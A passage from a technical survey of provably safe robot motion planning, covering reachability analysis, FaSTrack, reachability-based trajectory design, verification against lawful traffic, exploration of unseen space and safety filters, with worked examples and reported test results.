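A state s is safe if V(s) ≥ 0. The model lets a disturbance, such as wind, respond instantly to the robot's actions. Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the possible winds will happen to be the worst one for the robot's choice, even though real wind doesn't react to the robot.

For the car with brakes of 4 to 5 m/s², g is the distance d to the wall, and the best strategy is to brake fully. In the worst case, the car stops after v²/8 metres, so

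V(d, v) = d − v²/8.

At 10 m/s and 15 m from the wall, V is 2.5, so the car can stop with 2.5 m to spare even if the brakes are at their weakest. At the same speed and 11 m from the wall, V is −1.5, and the car may crash.

Most robots have no such simple formula. Their designers have to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation numerically, which for an unlimited time horizon reads

0 = min{ g(s) − V(s), max over actions, min over disturbances, of ∇V·f(s, a, w) }.

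Here f gives the rate at which the state changes under action a and disturbance w, so ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves. In the car example, d falls at rate v and the speed falls at the braking rate b, so V changes at rate −v + bv/4. This rate is zero when b = 4, which satisfies the equation. If the car coasts, b = 0 and V falls by v metres every second. The solution therefore also gives a controller, in which the robot can take any action while V is positive but must take the maximising action once V reaches zero.

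The usual numerical method stores V on a grid covering every combination of the state variables. With 100 points per variable, a car on a line needs 10,000 grid points, and a robot with five state variables needs 10 billion. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the grid method has been used in practice only up to six dimensions.

Some larger models split into parts that designers can solve separately. Bansal and colleagues describe a ten-dimensional quadrotor model that splits this way. When a model can't be split exactly, designers can treat one part's influence on another as a disturbance, which keeps the result safe but makes it more cautious.

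### FaSTrack: a bound from a chase

Solving this game for the whole robot and all its obstacles would take far too long to repeat whenever the robot detects something new. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the game to find the tracking error, which doesn't depend on where the obstacles are.

In their game, the simple planning model is the evader and the detailed model of the robot is the pursuer, while the disturbance acts against the robot. The state consists mainly of the robot's position relative to the planning model, so one solution applies everywhere on the map. For each starting state, the game's value function gives the largest distance that will ever separate the two models. The minimum of this function defines the tracking error bound.

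Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) prove, in a longer paper also called *FaSTrack*, that a robot that starts within the bound can always stay within it. The value at any moment is the largest distance still to come if the robot responds optimally to the worst possible planner movements and wind. A moment later, the remaining future is only part of the future already counted, so the largest distance can't have grown. If the planner's movements or the wind are less adverse than the worst case, the robot's task gets easier.

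During operation, any fast planner can guide the planning model past obstacles if it first enlarges them by the error bound. The robot may use any tracking controller while it is well inside the bound, but it must switch to the controller from the game when it reaches the edge. If the planning model can stop instantly, stopping it also provides a fallback, because the robot will stay within the error bound around the point where the model stopped.

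Chen and colleagues tested the method in simulations, including one in which a car model with five state variables tracked a planning model with three. Computing the bound on the tracking error took about 23 hours on a grid of 55 million points. They describe five variables as the most that is tractable. A sixth with 40 grid points would make the grid 40 times larger. The bound was 0.065 units of distance, but the actual error stayed below 0.05 because neither the planner nor the disturbance behaved as in the worst case.

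The quadrotor had ten state variables, but its model split into two parts with four variables each and a third with two. The larger parts each needed about 6 million grid points, while the whole model would have needed roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ at the same resolution. The planning model was a point that could change direction instantly and move at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, and the tracking bound was 0.9 m. The planner could therefore use only gaps wider than 1.8 m plus the width of the drone.

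The bound is this large partly because the planning point may do anything, including reversing repeatedly at full speed, which a sensible planner would rarely command. Kousik and colleagues argue that FaSTrack therefore has to allow for too many trajectories. They also point out that the numerical solution on a grid isn't guaranteed to overestimate the error, so the theorem applies to the exact solution but not necessarily to the stored one.

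No fixed bound exists for some pairs of models, because the planning model can keep getting further away from the other model. In these cases, Chen and colleagues compute a bound that grows over time and is valid only for a limited period.

### Zonotopes and slicing

RTD allows only the trajectories in its family, so the error bound doesn't have to cover arbitrary trajectories. The parameters can vary continuously, so there are still infinitely many plans. To check them quickly, the planner needs a description of all their reachable sets from which it can extract the set for any one plan.

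Kousik and colleagues originally used polynomials for this. The computation for a small car-like robot with a rectangular body needed up to 504 GB of memory, though only once and in advance. Later versions of the method use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are called generators. In a plane, two generators that point in different directions give a parallelogram, and a third direction makes it a hexagon. Adding an error to a zonotope only means adding more generators, which makes these shapes convenient for reachability calculations.

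Take the plans "drive at speed k for half a second, then brake", with k between 8 and 12 m/s. Let p be the distance at which the car comes to rest. Writing k = 10 + 2β₁ gives

p = 0.5k + k²/10 = 15 + 5β₁ + 0.4β₁².

A zonotope can't contain the squared term directly. But this term always lies between 0 and 0.4, so we can replace it with 0.2 plus or minus 0.2. Adding the tracking error of 0.3 m gives a zonotope in the plane of p and k:

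- centre (15.2, 10);
- generator (5, 2), which links the stopping distance to the chosen speed;
- generators (0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0), for the approximation and the tracking error.

This set includes stopping distances from 9.7 to 20.7 m, so an obstacle at 18 m would rule out the set as a whole. But the car will follow only one plan, and choosing its speed fixes β₁, an operation called slicing. At k = 10, β₁ is 0 and the stopping distance is between 14.7 and 15.7 m. At k = 12, β₁ is 1 and the stopping distance is between 19.7 and 20.7 m. The tracking error can't be sliced because the planner doesn't know it in advance.

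The planner can now turn the obstacle into a limit on k. Avoiding the obstacle requires 15.7 + 5β₁ ≤ 18, so β₁ ≤ 0.46 and k ≤ 10.9 m/s. An exact calculation would allow 11.0 m/s, so the approximation lowers the limit by about 0.1 m/s. If the designer splits the range of speeds in half, the squared term varies by only 0.1 m in each half, and the approximation lowers the limit by less.

*REFINE* (2022) applies slicing to cars and fixes the predicted initial velocity as well as the plan's parameters. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives each plan a separate zonotope for every short interval of time and uses another set of zonotopes to cover the tracking error and the robot's body. Both sets also depend on how the robot is moving at the start, with separate versions for different ranges of initial conditions.

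The error bound is the least rigorous part of these calculations. Shao and colleagues found that standard reachability tools gave overly conservative bounds, so they simulated the robot from the extreme corners of each range and enclosed the results in boxes. They prove that these extremes give the largest error for a simplified motor moving in one dimension, but they don't prove this for the complete robots. Kousik and colleagues fitted their error function to simulated tracking data. The theorems are valid if these bounds are correct, which sampling doesn't prove.

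### Making the check fast enough

Even after the reachable sets have been computed, a planner can't compare them with every point of every obstacle. Kousik and colleagues enlarge each obstacle slightly and check only a finite number of points on its new boundary. The gaps between the points are narrower than the robot, so it can get only a little way through. Their Segway, a two-wheeled robot with a circular body of radius 0.38 m, can get at most about 5 cm through a gap of 37 cm. If they enlarge every obstacle by 5 cm and place points no more than 37 cm apart along its straight sides, with closer spacing round the corners, the robot can't touch the real obstacle without first hitting one of the points.

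Kousik and colleagues also avoid computing braking separately. At its top speed of 1.25 m/s, the Segway covers 0.625 m during its 0.5 s planning time and needs up to another 0.625 m to stop. They therefore compute reachable sets for one second of driving without braking, which covers the same 1.25 m. If the robot has to stop after half a second, it brakes along the path it was already following and comes to rest inside the set that the planner has checked. This works only if the robot stays inside the set while braking, which they checked by experiment and simulation.

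### What happened in tests

Kousik and colleagues compared RTD with two common planners in 1,000 simulated rooms, each with 6 to 15 randomly placed boxes. One was a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), which builds a plan from many random manoeuvres. The other was nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC), which optimises a sequence of actions under a detailed model. All three had half a second to plan.

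| Planner | Reached the goal | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| RTD | 96.3% | 0% |
| RRT | 78.2% | 2.4% |
| NMPC | 0% | 0% |

The RRT planner also tried to end its plans with braking, but it had no proven bound on how far the Segway could stray from them. In one room, the Segway entered a gap between boxes, and the planner failed to find a new plan. The Segway braked along its previous path but didn't follow it exactly and touched a box. NMPC avoided crashes only because it rarely found a plan in time, so the Segway hardly moved. When given ten seconds per plan, NMPC reached the goal in 97% of rooms and crashed in 0.6%.

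A wider safety margin can also prevent crashes without a reachable set. When Kousik and colleagues enlarged the obstacles by 0.65 m and allowed ten seconds for planning, RRT never crashed but reached the goal in only about 72% of rooms. On a simulated road, where the obstacles were more predictable, RRT reached the goal in 97.6% of trials and RTD in 95.4%, but RRT crashed once in 1,000 trials.

In these simulations, the robot moved exactly as the detailed model predicted, so the absence of crashes is good evidence that the planning algorithm works but not that the model is accurate. The hardware trials are more relevant to the model's accuracy, though there were far fewer of them. A small car-like robot made 26 runs at up to 1.5 m/s past cardboard boxes it had not seen before, without a crash.

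### Checking driving plans against lawful traffic

Unlike boxes, other road users can move into a space that was free when the planner checked it. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich therefore computes reachable sets for them too. In a dissertation from the group, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) explains why the checks have to happen during the drive. Verifying a driving policy in advance would mean identifying every traffic situation that could occur, and repeating the process whenever the policy changed. A check made during the drive needs to consider only the present situation.

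The calculation starts with each nearby vehicle's reachable set, which is everywhere it could go given its position, speed and physical limits. It then removes behaviour that would break traffic rules, such as overtaking where a sign forbids it. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) shows that simply cutting forbidden areas out of the reachable set leaves it larger than necessary. A more careful calculation gives a smaller set that still contains all lawful behaviour, which leaves the self-driving car more room.

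The car then needs an intended trajectory and a fail-safe one. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the safety check passes only if the fail-safe trajectory avoids every position that other road users could occupy in the worst case. If a new plan fails the check, the car can use the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) bases its guarantee on the same induction as above.

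Suppose our car is following another, both at 20 m/s. The car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s², so it could stop in 25 m. Ours needs 10 m for its planning time, 40 m for braking and 0.3 m for its tracking error. The gap between them must therefore be at least 50.3 − 25 = 25.3 m. A planner that assumed the car in front would probably continue at 20 m/s would accept a much shorter gap, and would usually still avoid a collision.

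The uncertainty grows quickly with time. If the car in front can also accelerate at up to 4 m/s², its possible positions span 12/2 = 6 m after one second and 24 m after two. A gentle fail-safe manoeuvre takes longer to reach a safe state, so the planner must predict further ahead, and the larger sets of possible positions may rule out reasonable plans. *Tackling Occlusions* uses fail-safe braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution.

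The final state of the manoeuvre must also remain safe after the prediction ends. Althoff's group calls a state "invariably safe" if it stays safe for an unlimited time. *SanDRA* (2025), in which a large language model proposes driving decisions, computes fail-safe manoeuvres to such states in parallel with the normal plan. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to rule out plans that would break traffic rules, but for safety it uses all their possible movements.

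This approach can't prevent every collision, because another driver may cross the centre line illegally or hit a stationary car from behind. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) calls the guarantee "legal safety", since the self-driving car should not be to blame for any collision that still occurs. If the planner had to allow for all unlawful behaviour, most roads would be unusable, because an oncoming car could swerve into the wrong lane at any moment.

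### Planning for a robot arm

Verification is slower for robot arms because every link has to stay clear of obstacles. In *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) enclose an arm's links in six ellipsoids and allow for obstacles whose size, shape and position are uncertain. A full formal check of one 15-step trajectory took about 3.8 s. Their system replans six times a second, so one check would last about 23 planning cycles, and the planner has to compare many trajectories in each cycle.

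The system therefore compares the candidates in a fast physics simulator and applies the formal check only to the next predicted state before the arm moves. It worked on a real arm in a task shared with a person, using a neural network trained only in simulation to predict the arm's motion.

The speed comes with a weaker guarantee than RTD's. The formal check limits the probability of a collision instead of excluding one under all bounded errors. The limit applies to each check separately, so the risk can add up over a run. Checking the next state also doesn't ensure that the arm will have a safe action afterward, as RTD's verified fallback is meant to.

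### What the guarantee covers

RTD, FaSTrack and online verification in traffic aim for worst-case guarantees. For the example car, the guarantee is that it will not hit anything if all of the following are true:

- its tracking error never exceeds 0.3 m, whatever the wind, the road surface and the brakes do;
- its sensors detect every obstacle within their range and locate it to within a known error;
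- other road users stay within the behaviour that the planner allowed for.

A designer can relax each condition, but the robot must then move more cautiously. Kousik and colleagues allowed for a localisation error of 0.1 m in each direction by enlarging every obstacle by that amount. They also treated hidden and unexplored areas as obstacles, so the robot had to be able to stop before reaching them. In traffic, the designer can allow for harder braking by other cars, and the planner will then keep a greater distance from them.

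Krasowski considers the behaviour of other road users harder to model than the robot. Engineers often have a model of their own vehicle, or can estimate one from recorded drives, but they don't know what another driver intends to do. Defining safety is also difficult, because a definition that is too strict may allow only trivial solutions, such as standing still at a junction.

### Safe, but not necessarily successful

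A robot with these guarantees can still fail to reach its goal. The Segway's plans covered at most about a second, so a separate route planner divided the journey into waypoints, and RTD was used only to get the robot close to the next one. In one simulated room, the Segway turned north too sharply and had to brake. RTD then found a safe way south, and the route planner sent the robot further south towards a gap that RTD could not safely enter. The robot got stuck there without crashing, although there was a route to the goal.

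Better waypoints might have avoided this, but somebody has to work out how to choose them. On the simulated road, Kousik and colleagues found by trial that placing the waypoint 4 m ahead made the robot change lanes early enough. Shao and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind RTD, list its short planning horizon and hand-tuned route planner as weaknesses. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of planning among moving obstacles, finds more broadly that the performance of classical planners often depends on hand-crafted costs and manually tuned parameters.

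These planners also do not improve with experience. The Segway could make the same wrong turn every time it entered a room under the same conditions, because the planning cycle does not record that the turn led to a dead end. Reinforcement learning is designed to learn from such long-term consequences. Shao and colleagues use it to choose the plan's parameters, while still using the reachable sets to determine which plans the robot may execute.

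## Planning into space the robot has not yet seen

A planner can check its plans only against obstacles it has data on, and a robot entering an unfamiliar building has data on little more than the room it is in. Its dynamics may be well understood, but it has to build the map from its sensors as it moves. Planners that guarantee safety in this situation usually treat a place as occupied until a sensor has shown that it is free. The edge of the area seen so far then acts as a wall, and the robot must always be able to avoid hitting it.

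### What the rule costs

Suppose the example car, which brakes at 5 m/s², has a sensor range of 12 m. It must be able to stop within those 12 m, so v²/10 ≤ 12, which gives a top speed of about 11 m/s. If half a second passes between a sensor reading and the start of braking, the car travels another v/2 metres in that time. The condition becomes v/2 + v²/10 ≤ 12, and the top speed falls to about 8.7 m/s.

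| Sensor range | Top speed, no delay | Top speed, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 7.7 m/s | 5.6 m/s |
| 12 m | 11.0 m/s | 8.7 m/s |
| 24 m | 15.5 m/s | 13.2 m/s |
| 48 m | 21.9 m/s | 19.6 m/s |

Without a delay, doubling the range raises the top speed by only 41%, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The top speed depends on how far the car can see along its path, which may be much less than the sensor's range. At a blind corner with 3 m of visible road, the car with the half-second delay has to slow to 3.5 m/s.

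### The best that a safe planner can do

In *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) show that a robot that must never collide has to follow this rule. They call a policy safe if its next action can't cause a collision in any environment consistent with what the robot has perceived so far. One such environment has obstacles everywhere the robot hasn't seen. A safe policy must therefore keep the robot out of inevitable collision states, meaning states from which it couldn't avoid a collision if all unseen space were occupied, even if it has good reason to believe that the space is empty.

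The usual standard for a planner is the best collision-free path on a complete map. Safe policies often can't match it. On an empty road 120 m long, a car with a complete map and a speed limit of 20 m/s needs 6 seconds. If the car instead relies on a sensor with a 12 m range and no delay, it can't safely exceed 11 m/s and needs about 11 seconds.

Janson and colleagues therefore define a fairer standard. Let σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_N be the robot's successive actions, and let Fₖ₋₁ be all the free space it will have seen by the end of action k − 1. The standard is the lowest total cost

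c(σ₁) + c(σ₂) + … + c(σ_N)

for which σ_N ends at the goal and every action σₖ avoids the inevitable collision states that would exist if everything outside Fₖ₋₁ were solid. For the empty road, this is the 11 seconds. No safe policy can do better, because every safe policy satisfies these conditions.

The bound is also tight, meaning that some safe policy achieves it. This policy starts with a guess at the whole map and follows the lowest-cost path that would meet the conditions above if the guess were right. When the robot perceives an obstacle that contradicts the guess, the policy revises the guess and plans again. A correct guess gives the minimum cost. A wrong guess can make the journey longer but can't cause a collision, since the safety condition at each step depends only on what the robot has seen. The guess could come from an old floor plan or a neural network. As in SafeOpt, pessimistic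 safety checks make it possible to use optimistic assumptions when choosing where to go.

Computing the best path for each guess takes too long, so Janson and colleagues simplified the problem. Their planner accepts a state only if the robot could stop in time by braking while going straight, turning left or turning right. This may reject some safe states but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The planner plans only as far as a temporary goal just beyond the seen area. It assumes unseen space is free, except that walls continue for a few centimetres past where they disappear from view.

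They tested the planner in 500 simulated hallways, each 1.2 m wide, and compared it with an earlier method that had learned from 50,000 sample hallways to predict the probability of a collision. The new planner never collided. The earlier method matched its average travel time only at a collision probability of roughly 5%, and the earlier method's travel times rose steeply as that probability approached zero.

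These times were relative to those of a planner with the complete map. They show which method was faster, but not how close either came to the lower bound, which required too much computation to find even in simulation.

The planner also took corners wide without being programmed to. A wide turn is longer, but it lets the robot see further round the corner and so go faster. In a maze, this let the robot detect a dead end early and turn back with little delay.

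On a laptop, each plan took from 0.54 s in the maze to 1.34 s in a model of an office building. That is slow for a fast vehicle. If the example car took 1.34 s to react, its top speed with a 12 m sensor would be about 6.1 m/s.

### Updating the safe set as the map grows

Checking a few stopping manoeuvres is quick, but it can miss other ways of staying safe. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) instead computes every state from which the robot can stay inside the seen free space forever, despite any disturbance within given bounds. It uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and counts all unseen space as part of the failure set. Any planner can steer the robot inside the resulting safe set, and the controller from the same computation takes over at the boundary.

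Planning is difficult here because every sensor reading changes the failure set. If obstacles don't move and the sensor makes no mistakes, however, space seen to be free stays free, so a new reading can only enlarge the safe set. An old safe set therefore remains valid, and a slow update makes the robot more cautious but doesn't endanger it.

Bajcsy and colleagues speed up the update in two ways. The first is a warm start, which reuses the previous value function except where the sensor has found new free space. There, it resets the values to the usual starting point, the distance to the nearest obstacle or unseen area. The old values are never higher than this distance, so the calculation starts at or below the usual starting point everywhere. Bajcsy and colleagues prove that it also ends at or below the exact answer, so any error is on the cautious side.

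The second is a local update, which also avoids recalculating the whole grid:

1. List the newly free grid points and their neighbours.
2. Update the values at the listed points.
3. Remove the points whose values have stopped changing.
4. Add the neighbours of the remaining points, and repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

They tested both on a simulated car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. The car had either a lidar, a laser scanner with a range of 3 m in every direction, or a camera with a 60° field of view and a range of 20 m. The table gives the average time per update, in seconds, for two path planners.

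| Sensor and planner | Full calculation | Warm start | Local update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, random tree | 45.7 | 26.3 | 0.6 |
| Camera, smooth curves | 51.7 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Lidar, random tree | 21.1 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Lidar, smooth curves | 25.3 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

The local update was 19 to 77 times faster than the full calculation and wrongly excluded only 0.2% to 0.5% of states. The car reached its goal without a collision in every combination. The safety controller stepped in more often with the camera because its narrow view left more of the surroundings unknown.

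An update of about a second is fast enough for this robot, which moves at up to 1 m/s. The example car at 8.7 m/s would travel nearly three quarters of its 12 m sensor range in that time, so it would often have to brake for space that its sensor had already found to be free.

Bajcsy and colleagues also tested the method with a neural network that steered a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, from camera images. The network alone drove the robot into a chair, but with the safety controller, the robot turned away from the chair and reached its goal. This was a single demonstration, and the sensing was better than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers had mapped the room beforehand to avoid errors and delays in live mapping, and they revealed only the part within the camera's view.

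### When the vehicle cannot stop

A robot that can brake to a standstill within the area it has seen always has a fallback. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback is to circle. If it flies at 20 m/s and can turn at up to 0.5 radians per second, its tightest circle has a radius of 20/0.5 = 40 m, so it needs a clear space at least 80 m across.

Circling keeps the aircraft safe but may not let it finish its journey. Suppose it flies through a gap into a large cavern, where it has room to circle but can't line up with the gap to get out again. It can then only circle until it runs out of fuel. A safe set like that of Bajcsy and colleagues would allow the aircraft to enter the cavern, since it requires only that the aircraft can avoid collisions forever.

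In *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments*, Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin (2018) therefore add a second requirement. They call a state viable if the robot already has a safe route from it to either its starting point, called home, or the goal. A route is safe only if the robot stays within seen free space, with a margin for tracking error and wind. They compute this margin with FaSTrack.

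Their planner finds viable states by building a graph of states joined by safe routes, starting from home. It alternates between two steps:

- **Outbound expansion.** Pick a random state in the seen free space and look for a safe route to it from a state already in the graph. If there is one, add the new state. The robot could now get there, but it may not be able to get back.
- **Inbound consolidation.** Take a state that the robot can reach and look for a safe route from it to any state already known to be viable. If there is one, mark the state as viable. Every state on the way out to it is then viable too, because the robot could continue through it and return.

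The robot follows only routes through viable states. It usually heads for the unvisited viable state nearest the goal, but sometimes picks one at random. The planned route always continues from there back to home, so the robot has a complete loop to follow even if the planner produces no new route. It rarely has to complete the loop, since it can switch to a better route on the way. Once the goal is in the viable part of the graph, the robot goes there.

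### Why the robot finds the goal

The proof has two parts. The first is an induction, like the one for RTD, showing that the robot can always reach home or the goal safely. The robot starts with a loop through home that lies entirely in free space it has already seen. Each new route consists of viable states, so the robot can still reach home or the goal from it. If the planner finds no new route, the robot can continue on the old one, which is still safe because free space stays free.

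This also means that if the robot could have found the goal from home, it still can after exploring, because it can go home and start again. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call this property liveness, and they guarantee both liveness and safety.

The second part shows that the robot keeps making progress. Random sampling fills the reachable free space more and more densely, and every route has some chance of visiting any given viable state that the robot hasn't visited. If any unseen area can be explored safely, the robot will eventually see it, and the planner will add states there to the graph. Since the map is finite, the planner will add the goal to the graph with probability 1 if the robot can reach it by routes that are viable at every step.

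"With probability 1" refers only to finding the goal. The guarantee against collisions is not probabilistic and holds for any disturbance within the assumed bounds. The theorem does not limit how long finding the goal can take. If each new route had a 2% chance of revealing the missing part of the map, the robot would still have about a 13% chance of not finding it in 100 routes. In a real building, the chance per route could be much lower than 2%. The proof also assumes a lower-level planner that finds a route to a sampled state whenever one exists.

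Some goals are excluded even though a route to them exists. For example, a constant-speed car may have a goal in an alley too narrow to turn round in. If the car can detect a clear route all the way to the goal while it still has room to turn away, it may enter, because a state with a safe route to the goal is viable. If the goal is too far into the alley to be within sensor range at that point, the car never enters, even if the alley is clear. The definition also assumes that the journey ends at the goal, so an aircraft would need a goal where it could land or keep circling.

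Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the planner in one simulated environment, where a quadrotor followed routes planned for a car with a constant speed and a minimum turning radius. The goal was straight ahead of home, but a narrow dead end lay just beyond the sensor's range. The planner began with tight loops near home, gradually widened them and eventually found a way round to the goal. The researchers don't claim that the routes are efficient, and they didn't run a competing planner, though one that treated unseen space as free would probably have flown straight into the dead end.

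### Two versions of being able to return

This is close to the idea behind Moldovan and Abbeel's safe exploration method and SafeMDP. All three methods prevent the robot from taking steps it can't come back from, but they differ in what the robot has to learn.

| | Viability in motion planning | Moldovan and Abbeel | SafeMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Which space is free | Where actions lead | Which states are safe |
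| Assumed | Robot model with bounded disturbances, exact sensor | Correct prior belief about the possible models | Known effects of actions, smooth safety function |
| Way back | To home, or on to the goal | To home | To the region already certified |
| Guarantee | Worst-case | Return with probability at least p | Safe with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Learned | The map | The transition model | A safety estimate for every state |

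In the earlier ledge example, Moldovan and Abbeel's agent didn't know whether it could climb back up, and its lower bound on the probability of doing so was 0.6. If the required probability is 0.6 or less, the agent may drop down and risk being unable to return. A motion planner for the same robot would have a model of what the robot can climb. If the ledge were too high, the planner would keep the robot at the top until the sensors had revealed another complete route back, such as a ramp.

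Motion planning can give a stronger guarantee because it makes stronger assumptions. Moldovan and Abbeel can't guarantee a safe return with certainty, because an agent that is unsure of its own dynamics can't be sure that any route back will work. In motion planning, a route back through space the robot has already seen is as reliable as the robot model and the sensor.

SafeMDP can also certify that a place is safe without measuring it, by assuming that safety changes slowly with distance. Such an assumption can't predict whether there is a chair behind a door, so the planner of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues has to wait until the robot can see the space. Its certification therefore doesn't depend on an assumption about smoothness that could be wrong.

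The planner learns only the map. A drone that has flown for an hour in still air keeps the same margin for the strongest wind its designer allowed for, because the tracking error bound was fixed before take-off. By contrast, Moldovan and Abbeel's agent can use what it learns about one transition to update its beliefs about others, and the updated beliefs may imply that it can return from more places than before.

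### Learned safe sets for unknown and moving surroundings

All three planners above assume that nothing moves. If people or vehicles are moving nearby, they can block space that was free, including the route home, and the proofs no longer hold. The safe set may then shrink from one sensor reading to the next, so a slow update can also be dangerous.

Derajić avoids most of the delay by training a neural network in advance on Hamilton–Jacobi solutions for many surroundings. In the version for static obstacles, a large network takes a map of distances to nearby obstacles as input and outputs the weights of a much smaller network. The small network estimates the value function at any state, so the planner can query it many times while planning a route. The large network takes about 2 ms per map, compared with 1 to 2 s for a numerical solution on the same hardware.

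The planner requires each plan to end in the estimated safe set. This matters most for short plans, which can otherwise end in an inevitable collision state. Derajić tested the planner on a delivery robot that drove at a constant speed and couldn't brake, using ten arrangements of static obstacles. The network was trained only on maps from a simulated warehouse. The table gives the share of arrangements in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

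| Length of plan | Must not touch obstacles | Must also limit rate of approach | Must end in learned safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1 s | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 s | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 s | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The two simpler planners caught up as their plans got longer, because they could then detect more collisions in advance. In simulation, the learned safe set kept its advantage in a house whose layout was unlike any in the training data.

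A 90% success rate is far from a worst-case guarantee, and Derajić does not claim one. On the validation maps for the constant-speed robot, the network classified 1.6% of all states as safe when the numerical solution classified them as unsafe. The method also assumes that every obstacle comes into view while the robot can still avoid it, rather than treating unseen space as occupied. For static obstacles that first appear at the edge of the sensor's range, this assumption requires the range, minus the distance travelled between readings, to exceed the distance at which an obstacle becomes unavoidable. This gives a speed limit much like the one at the start of this section. But an obstacle that emerges from behind a nearby corner can break the assumption at any speed.

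A later version rules out the worst kind of network error, which is marking a state inside an obstacle as safe. It calculates the distance to the nearest obstacle directly and lets the network only subtract from it. Since the distance is already negative inside an obstacle, the result there is always negative too. The network can still make an unsafe state outside an obstacle look safe by subtracting too little. For the example car at 10 m/s and 8 m from a wall, the correct amount to subtract is the stopping distance of 10 m, which gives −2 and marks the state as unsafe. If the network subtracts only 7 m, the result is +1 and the planner accepts a state from which the car will crash.

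This version also handles moving obstacles, by assuming each one keeps its current speed and direction. In 100 simulated scenarios, a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s had to get past six cylinders moving at 1 m/s. The robot succeeded in 76% of the scenarios with half-second plans and 82% with three-second plans. A planner that only kept its distance from the predicted obstacles succeeded in 33% and 74%. The cylinders reversed direction at the edges of the test area, which broke the assumption about their motion and may explain some of the failures.

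On the real robot, the method avoided the crossing pedestrians in all ten trials, while the best alternatives succeeded in seven. This result is encouraging, but a planner that failed in a quarter of such encounters would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten.

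## Safety filters that correct a learner's actions

RTD's safety proof doesn't depend on how the planner chooses among the plans that pass its check. It only requires the robot to have a verified fallback at the start of every cycle. An engineer can therefore put the check between the robot and any other source of actions, such as a neural network still in training. Used this way, the check is a safety filter, which *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) defines as a runtime process that monitors a system and changes its control input when necessary to preserve safety.

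Every filter has three parts. A monitor predicts whether the robot could still stay safe after the proposed action. A fallback provides a safe action if the proposed one fails the check. An intervention rule determines what the robot does instead, which may be the fallback or an action closer to the proposed one.

The safety argument is the same induction as for RTD, so the learner can be untrained, mistaken or even hostile.

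### Checking a value function

One kind of monitor uses the value function V from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which gives the smallest distance to failure that the robot can guarantee against the worst disturbance. If f(s, a, w) is the state that follows action a under disturbance w, the filter accepts a when

min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) ≥ 0,

and otherwise switches to the action that keeps V as high as possible. This is a least-restrictive filter, because it intervenes only when the proposed action could take the robot out of the largest controlled-invariant safe set.

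For the car whose brakes give exactly 5 m/s², V = d − v²/10. When the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 15 m from the wall, the learner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The car would then be 14.0 m from the wall and need 10.2 m to stop, so the filter accepts the action. If the learner keeps proposing the same action, the filter takes over after about 0.4 s and brakes fully.

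The check is fast because the designer has computed V in advance. A robot with too many state variables for the grid method needs an approximation of V, and a filter that intervenes only at the last moment leaves little room for error in that approximation.

### Simulating the fallback

A filter does not need V if it has a model of the robot and a specific fallback. Before each step, it simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepts the action if the simulated robot avoids every obstacle and ends in a state where it can remain safely, such as standing still. For the car above, the simulated car travels 1.0 m while accelerating and 10.2 m while braking, a total of 11.2 m. This is less than 15 m, so the filter accepts the action.

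The filter's decision depends on the fallback. If the fallback is to brake gently at 2 m/s², the car needs 25.5 m to stop from 10.1 m/s, and the filter rejects the same action even though harder braking would keep the car safe. A backup rollout therefore identifies a smaller set of states as safe than the value function does, unless the fallback is the best possible one.

A predictive filter also searches for a better correction by optimising a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal and whose last state is one where the fallback works. Suppose the car is 11.1 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the learner again proposes +1 m/s². The simulated manoeuvre needs 11.2 m, so a simple filter would brake fully. The predictive filter would instead let the car accelerate at about 0.49 m/s² for a tenth of a second, which still leaves enough room to stop.

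This optimisation takes longer than one simulation and may not finish before the robot has to act. If it doesn't, the robot can continue with the last plan that passed, as in SafeMPC. Model error is a more serious problem because it requires the filter to check the whole reachable set instead of one simulated path. For a robot with complicated dynamics, that set may be hard to compute or so large that the filter rejects most useful actions.

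### A barrier that takes effect earlier

Control barrier functions limit how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. The designer chooses a function h that is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then requires

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where the constant α > 0 sets how fast the margin may shrink. At the edge, h is 0 and may not fall any further. Inside the set, h may fall, but never faster than exponential decay, so it never drops below zero.

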